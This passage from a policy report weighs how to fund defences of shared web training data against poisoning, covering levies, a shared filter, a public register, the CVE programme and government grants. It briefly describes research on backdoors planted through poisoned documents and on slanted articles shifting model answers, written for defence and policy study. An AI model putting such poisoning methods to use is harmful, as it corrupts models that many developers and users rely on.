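| Main rival | $7 billion | 30% | $2 million | $3.5 million | $3 million |
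| Social network that gives its models away | $800 million | 25% | $2 million | $400,000 | $2.5 million |
| Start-up | $200 million | 4% | $2 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| University laboratory | $0 | 1% | $2 million | $0 | $100,000 |

Equal shares are simple, and the 2014 fund asked every company for the same amount, but they would favour the companies that least need help. A share of $2 million is 1% of the start-up's revenue and less than 0.02% of the market leader's. The university would probably stop training models rather than pay it.

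Dividing the cost by revenue makes every company with sales pay the same proportion of its revenue, 0.05%. It also charges more to developers with more paying customers, who are among the people a poisoned model could harm. But a company can give its model away and earn money from something else. The social network in this example does a quarter of all the training but pays only 4% of the levy, even though thousands of deployers may build on its models. It would also be hard to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income counts as AI revenue.

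Compute is harder to disguise as something else, and many developers already have to document it under the EU's AI Act. But it is an imperfect measure of how much web data a developer uses. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If two developers train models on the same 10 trillion tokens, one with 100 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion, the developer of the larger model would pay four times as much for using the same text. A developer that trained only on licensed books would also pay for a service it hardly needed. The levy could include a discount for developers that prove they use little web data, though checking this would take time and require access to their records.

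Charging developers for each token of web text they use would match fees to use more closely. But it would also reward them for hiding their sources, and outsiders could seldom check their figures.

Of these methods, compute seems the best basis for the levy, with an exemption for small developers. The exemption would add little to the other developers' bills. If the start-up and the university paid nothing, the market leader's bill would rise from $4 million to about $4.2 million. Britain's economic crime levy, which helps pay for action against money laundering, has a similar exemption. The businesses it covers pay a fixed amount based on their size, except those with British revenue below £10.2 million, which pay nothing.

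At its recent rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in the full $10 million in less than 80 minutes, so the largest developers are more likely to worry about losing control over their data and secrets than about the money.

### Would the funders control it?

Companies that pay for a service can influence whom it helps. In OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024), Alpha-Omega describes itself as a "Directed Fund" with Google, AWS and Microsoft as its continuing stakeholders, and credits this arrangement for efficient decisions. Quick decisions are valuable in a crisis, but three companies choosing which software to protect may overlook projects that matter mainly to other people.

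A fund for web data could have the same bias. Its largest members might ask for better screening of English text and show little interest in Latvian. They might also want to put sites that criticise them on the register, or to treat every protest against AI as poisoning.

The service could guard against this by giving maintainers, researchers and site owners a majority on its board. Let's Encrypt takes a middle course, with a mixed board. The ten directors of ISRG, which runs it, include employees of AWS, Cisco, Mozilla and OVHcloud, people from a university and a digital rights group, and independent members. Publishing the reasons for each entry in the register would help outsiders spot abuse. A levy is better here than donations, because a company that loses an argument can't threaten to stop paying.

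### One filter for everyone

If every developer relied on the same filter, an attacker who got past it would reach all of them. Suppose ten developers each have a private filter that catches 90% of poisoned pages, and the filters make mistakes independently. A poisoned page would reach one developer on average, and the chance of its reaching all ten would be one in 10 billion. If they instead shared one filter that catches 95%, the average would fall to 0.5, but the chance of the page reaching all ten would rise to 5%.

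| | Ten private filters | One shared filter | Shared filter plus private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers reached | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of reaching at least one | 65% | 5% | About 3% |
| Chance of reaching all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 1 in 200 billion |

Real filters make many of the same mistakes, so combining them would help less than in the example. The example still shows why developers should add the shared filter to their own instead of replacing theirs with it. Some would be tempted to drop their own to save money, and a compulsory levy might increase that temptation.

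A screening service could also flag harmless pages by mistake. In January 2022, a technical error forced Let's Encrypt to cancel about 2 million certificates. If a screening service wrongly flagged that many pages, they could disappear from every dataset whose maintainers followed its advice. The service should therefore publish warnings and leave the pages in the archive, so that maintainers can decide for themselves whether to exclude them and can reverse that decision later.

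An attacker might also try to join the service, as Jia Tan joined xz, and could eventually mark poisoned pages as safe or remove them from the register. This would be harder if two employees had to approve each change and every change were recorded in a public log that nobody could rewrite. These precautions cost money, but a single organisation can afford them more easily than dozens of volunteer projects can.

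### Would a public register help attackers?

An attacker who finds their website on the register knows to move to another site. They may also learn which kinds of poison the service can detect by comparing the pages it has caught with those it has missed.

Software security offers some reassurance that publishing known threats is worthwhile. OpenSSF keeps a public record of malicious packages, including about 66,000 from npm, the main collection of JavaScript software, and 10,000 from its Python equivalent. Publishing the names alerts attackers, but it also lets every user check whether they have installed something dangerous. A public list of poisoned web pages would also alert attackers, but it would let anyone with an old copy of web data check whether it contains those pages.

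The service could limit the damage by publishing addresses and hashes but keeping its detection methods private. It could also warn maintainers and developers some weeks before telling the public, as researchers do when they give software companies time to fix a flaw. A long delay would be unfair to small users, who would keep training on data that larger companies knew was poisoned. The delay could be shorter than it is for software, because deleting a listed page takes far less time than writing and testing a fix.

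Covert attackers would probably learn something from the register whatever the service did. But many of them can already test their pages against the open filters that maintainers publish, which limits how much more they would learn. The register would help defenders most against old poison and careless attackers, and least against someone who uses a new website for every attack.

### Can competitors cooperate legally?

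Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and the largest AI developers are rivals in almost everything they sell. They could abuse a joint service by exchanging prices or product plans at its meetings. They could also agree to boycott a data supplier on the pretext that its pages were poisoned, or set a membership fee so high that start-ups couldn't afford it.

Sharing information about attacks is much less risky. In April 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from current or future prices. A list of poisoned addresses and hashes fits that description, although no court appears to have considered one.

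The levy would need more care, because revenue and training compute can reveal a company's plans. Developers could report these figures to an independent auditor, who would tell the service only how much to charge each one. Each developer should decide for itself whether to use a listed page. Start-ups and universities should get the warnings on the same terms as the companies that pay, which would make it harder for the largest developers to use the shared defence to gain an advantage over smaller groups.

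## Should governments pay?

Governments could make developers pay through a levy, or they could pay for the defence of shared web data themselves, out of taxes. The US government has funded a shared list of software flaws since 1999, and it nearly let the funding lapse in 2025. Several other governments supported centres that helped people clean infected computers, but the best study of those centres found no effect.

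### What taxes could buy that companies won't

Many people would benefit from cleaner data, but nobody can charge them for it. Readers rarely know that an answer is slanted, and university laboratories and speakers of less common languages may bring in too little money to pay for extra screening. A government can spread the cost across all taxpayers.

Some attackers also work for states. A country doesn't expect each factory to buy its own air defences, and a maintainer like LAION has even less chance against a foreign intelligence service. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a CSET brief, warned that Chinese and Russian government hackers had often attacked ordinary software at its source and might do the same to machine learning. It urged Congress to consider grants for "basic cleanup and hygiene". It also proposed public competitions to improve detection and a trusted source of checked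 copies of the most important datasets and tools.

The main objection is that taxpayers would subsidise some of the world's richest companies. In the earlier example, a $6 million screening service saved ten developers $10 million between them. If a government paid the whole bill, those companies would get the savings for free, even though they could have profitably bought the service themselves.

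Public money can also replace private money. OpenAI and Anthropic together gave Common Crawl $500,000 in 2024. If a government gave it $1 million a year and both companies then stopped giving, Common Crawl would gain only $500,000. The case for public money is therefore strongest for work that benefits society enough to justify its cost but doesn't benefit the companies enough for them to fund it.

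### The CVE list and its missing contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is the nearest equivalent to a public register of poisoned pages. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the list under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Federal records showed an award of about $40 million in 2024, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

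The government doesn't pay for all the work. More than 530 organisations, including software companies and national agencies, can number and describe flaws in their own areas, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They cover their own costs. About 40,000 flaws entered the list in 2024, so the public cost was about $1,000 per flaw, or less if the award also covered other programmes or later years.

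A register of poisoned pages could split the cost in the same way, with taxpayers funding a small central office and developers paying their own staff to write reports. But it would be harder to find people to write them. A software company's customers expect it to report flaws in its own products, whereas the owner of a poisoned website has no reason to report the poisoning.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE list of software flaws would expire the next day. The website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have stopped adding new flaws to the list. CISA extended the contract for 11 months that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. CISA later blamed the delay on a contracting review and said that the service had never stopped. But several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that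 its funding had come down to the last minute in the past too.

The CVE programme's funding now looks safer, though outsiders can't check. The January 2026 minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which advises the programme, recorded that there was "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member, said the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now appeared to have protected funding. The amount is secret, and the minutes record that MITRE's staff again refused to show a board member the contract.

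Even protected funding depends on Congress passing a budget. In mid-2026, Tod Beardsley, another board member, wrote for the security company runZero (2026) that American taxpayers still paid for the list year by year. A proposal in Congress would have let the programme carry over unspent money and accept voluntary contributions from abroad, but the House did not vote on it in July. The work is also growing. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, about 2.4 times the number in 2024.

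The scare is a weaker argument against public funding than it first appears. CISA and its parent department have kept the list running continuously for more than 26 years, and private funders have bad years too, as Let's Encrypt's uneven income shows. A short gap would also harm a register of poisoned pages less than it would harm the list, because attackers can exploit a new software flaw within days, while poison usually takes months to pass from a crawl into a model. The bigger danger would be losing experienced staff.

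Having several funders would reduce that danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argues that other countries should share the cost, since they benefit from a list that only the United States has ever funded. CISA said in September 2025 that it was considering other sources of money, but it was still the only federal sponsor in August 2026. In response to the crisis, board members founded a non-profit that could take over, and the EU's cybersecurity agency took on a larger role in the programme. Allor, who helped found the non-profit, suggested that it had less reason to take over once the funding improved.

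CISA opposes handing the list to a private body because companies have conflicts of interest. According to The Record, it pointed out that software companies can find it hard to be open about their own flaws. CISA has an interest in keeping the programme, but its argument has some merit. A developer that found poison in the training data of a model it had already released would also have to choose between warning others and protecting its reputation.

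### Paying to clean infected computers

Governments have also helped pay to clean up after attacks. A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, often to send spam. The computers' owners have little reason to pay for repairs, because they may notice nothing and most of the harm falls on other people. In the late 2000s, several governments sought help from internet providers.

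Internet providers were well placed to act. Someone who detects an infected computer sees only its internet address, and *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) points out that only the provider can link that address to a customer. Relatively few providers also needed to be persuaded. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) traced spam from 138 million addresses between 2005 and 2008. Of at least 4,000 providers worldwide, ten accounted for about 30% of the addresses and fifty for more than half.

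Shared web data is even more concentrated, since a few maintainers and one crawl provider, Common Crawl, supply much of the text. But Common Crawl doesn't know who downloads its files, so unlike an internet provider, it can't contact the people affected.

Most providers had not caused the infections but would have to pay staff to deal with them. One large provider with over four million customers told the researchers that it contacted about 1,000 a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected computer, reaching them all at that rate would have taken more than three years, even with no new infections.

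The German government helped pay for a national centre that the country's internet industry association opened in 2010. Internet providers told customers about infections on their computers, and the centre gave those customers free removal tools and telephone support. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had their own schemes.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tested whether such schemes worked by studying Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Defenders had taken over the web addresses that the worm contacted for instructions, so they could count the infected computers still connecting. The attackers had abandoned the worm, so any later fall in that count came mainly from people cleaning or replacing their machines.

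The researchers compared 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by 37% a year. At that rate, it takes five years to get rid of 90% of them. Countries with national centres did no better than the rest. If the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 54% of the time (p = 0.54).

The study doesn't prove the centres were useless. Only a few countries had one, so the test could have missed a modest effect, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything. If so, that was a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also showed signs of Conficker.

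A country's technological development and its use of unlicensed software explained far more, together accounting for 78% of the variation in how widely Conficker had spread at its peak, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and clean-ups are among the strongest tools available.

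Individual providers' choices probably mattered too. Van Eeten and colleagues found that providers of similar size could differ a hundredfold in the number of infected computers on their networks. Two North American providers that voluntarily warned customers about Conficker had relatively low infection levels, although they said some customers ignored repeated warnings.

For web data, this suggests that a government should be wary of funding an office that only sends warnings. It would probably do more good by paying programmers to make download tools skip every page on a register of known poison unless the user chose otherwise. Users would lose much less data than they do with strict hash checks, because the tools would skip only the listed pages. The government should also plan how to measure the results before spending the money.

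### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany pays for prevention as well. It set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022, less than a year after the Log4j disclosure, to maintain free software that many people rely on. The fund became the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. By late that year it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, or roughly €11 million a year.

The agency mostly pays a project's maintainers to carry out agreed tasks, instead of making donations. Log4j received nearly €600,000. FreeBSD received €686,400, partly to modernise the systems its developers use to build and test the software. Alpha-Omega, which is privately funded, gave FreeBSD a much smaller grant for audits, which found flaws.

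This method would suit some defences better than others. A maintainer could promise to publish a hash for every image by a certain date, and the agency could check that the hashes were there. Screening new crawls is harder to commission because the work never ends and nobody knows how much poison there is to find. Paying a maintainer a salary might work better for that, and the agency has begun to offer some maintainers longer-term support through a fellowship.

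No independent study appears to have compared the security of the projects the agency funded with that of similar projects it turned down. The agency can show that maintainers did useful work, but not how many attacks that work prevented. It concentrates on software, so a download tool like img2dataset might qualify for support, but a collection of web pages probably would not.

### What governments already fund

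Governments have paid for some of the most useful research on poisoning. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, led the experiments showing that 250 documents can create a simple backdoor. The institute also funds outside researchers, including through an £8.5 million grant programme on AI's risks to society. In the United States, the intelligence agencies' research office began a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. It included public tests of competing detectors, similar to the competitions Lohn later recommended.

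European governments put more into creating open data:

- OpenWebSearch.eu received €8.5 million from the EU for a three-year project, beginning in 2022, to crawl the web and build an open index for search engines. That is more than twice what Common Crawl spent per year in 2024, excluding donated storage.
- HPLT, another EU-funded project, has built text datasets in many languages from the archives of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.
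- OpenEuroLLM, which is developing open models for European languages, has a budget of €37.4 million, over half of it from the EU.

Current AI, a non-profit that wants to build a free public alternative to commercial AI, has the most money. It launched at a summit in Paris in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Google DeepMind, Salesforce and the Ford and MacArthur foundations also contributed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, it had commitments of more than $400 million by July 2026 and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but had only just begun spending.

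None of these programmes appears to pay anyone to keep checking an existing shared dataset for poison. The European projects filter their own data for quality, which removes some bad pages by accident. Research grants pay for new detectors, but usually not for the staff who would run them on every new crawl. Governments may also prefer to fund a new dataset or model because it is easier to announce than another year of maintenance.

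Current AI could fill this gap without raising more money. The service in the levy example, which screens each crawl, publishes hashes and keeps a register, would cost $10 million a year, or 2.5% of the $400 million. Current AI would also have its own reason to pay, because a public alternative for neglected languages will probably need web data that few others check.

### Who decides what counts as poison?

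A government that pays for filtering gains influence over what models learn. Beardsley notes that CISA held only three of the 24 seats on the CVE board but had "outsized influence" on the programme because it paid for everything. Such influence matters more for filtering than for software flaws, because programmers can usually test whether a flaw exists, while whether a political article is poison is often a matter of opinion.

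Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China's government by training it on more state-scripted articles. A government might get a similar effect by removing articles that criticise it, though nobody appears to have measured this. China already has rules for excluding material from training data. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, which includes material that conflicts with core socialist values.

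Democracies have had trouble with similar work. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued US government agencies, including CISA, for pressing social media companies to remove posts about elections and Covid-19. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they had no standing to sue, without deciding whether officials had gone too far. If CISA ran a list of poisoned news articles, it would probably face the same accusation within weeks. Other countries might not trust the list either. A source told CSO Online that some Europeans are already reluctant to send technical data about software flaws to a programme funded by the US government.

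A government could avoid most of this by paying only for work that doesn't require anyone to judge political claims. It could fund hashes, checks for expired domains, safer default settings, and searches for repeated trigger phrases or identical comments posted across thousands of sites. But these measures would miss much of the slanted political material, which is the best-documented influence on models' answers and one of the strongest reasons for public funding. Governments could still fund independent universities to study that material and publish their findings, and each maintainer would decide what to remove.

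### Grants, rules and matched money

A government could get the work done without paying the full cost by buying only models whose developers keep records of their sources and check them against a register of known poison. The developer would pay first and might recover some of the cost through higher prices. Developers usually sell the same model to many customers, so private buyers would benefit from the checks too.

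Such a rule works only on developers that want government business. If the checks cost $1 million a year, a developer earning $3 million in profit from public contracts would comply, but one earning $200,000 would give up the contracts. The rule also needs a standard that auditors can test against, or it will produce more certificates that reveal little about the data.

Matched funding suits work that a company would almost pay for. In the earlier example, covering another fifty languages would cost $2 million and save the ten developers $3.7 million in total. The largest developer would save only $1 million, so it refused to pay. If a government offered 60% of the cost, that developer would pay $800,000 and gain $200,000 overall. Taxpayers would spend $1.2 million, and the smaller developers and their users would get protection that nobody would otherwise have bought.

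The government would have to limit the offer to work that companies would not otherwise fund. The same developer was already willing to buy the basic $6 million service, so matching that at 60% would waste $3.6 million. Companies would have a reason to pretend they had never intended to pay, and this would be hard to disprove because their budgets are private.

| Form of support | Who pays | Gap it fills | Main weakness |
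|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Taxpayers | Better ways to detect poison | Nobody may maintain the results |
| Maintenance grants | Taxpayers | Hashes, safer defaults, staff for maintainers | Companies may give less |
| Public register | Taxpayers for the central office, contributors for their reports | Warnings that reach every user of the data | Political influence, yearly budgets |
| Procurement rules | Developers, then public buyers through prices | Customers' inability to see who screens | Little effect on developers without public contracts |
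| Matched funding | Taxpayers and companies | Work that mostly benefits people other than the payer | Companies choose the work and may exaggerate their need |

Maintenance grants could begin soonest, because a government can fund a few known organisations without a new law or an agreement among rivals. They would also be cheap. A grant of $866,000 a year would pay for the hypothetical team of five engineers at Common Crawl, and ten such teams would cost less than a quarter of the 2024 award for the CVE list.
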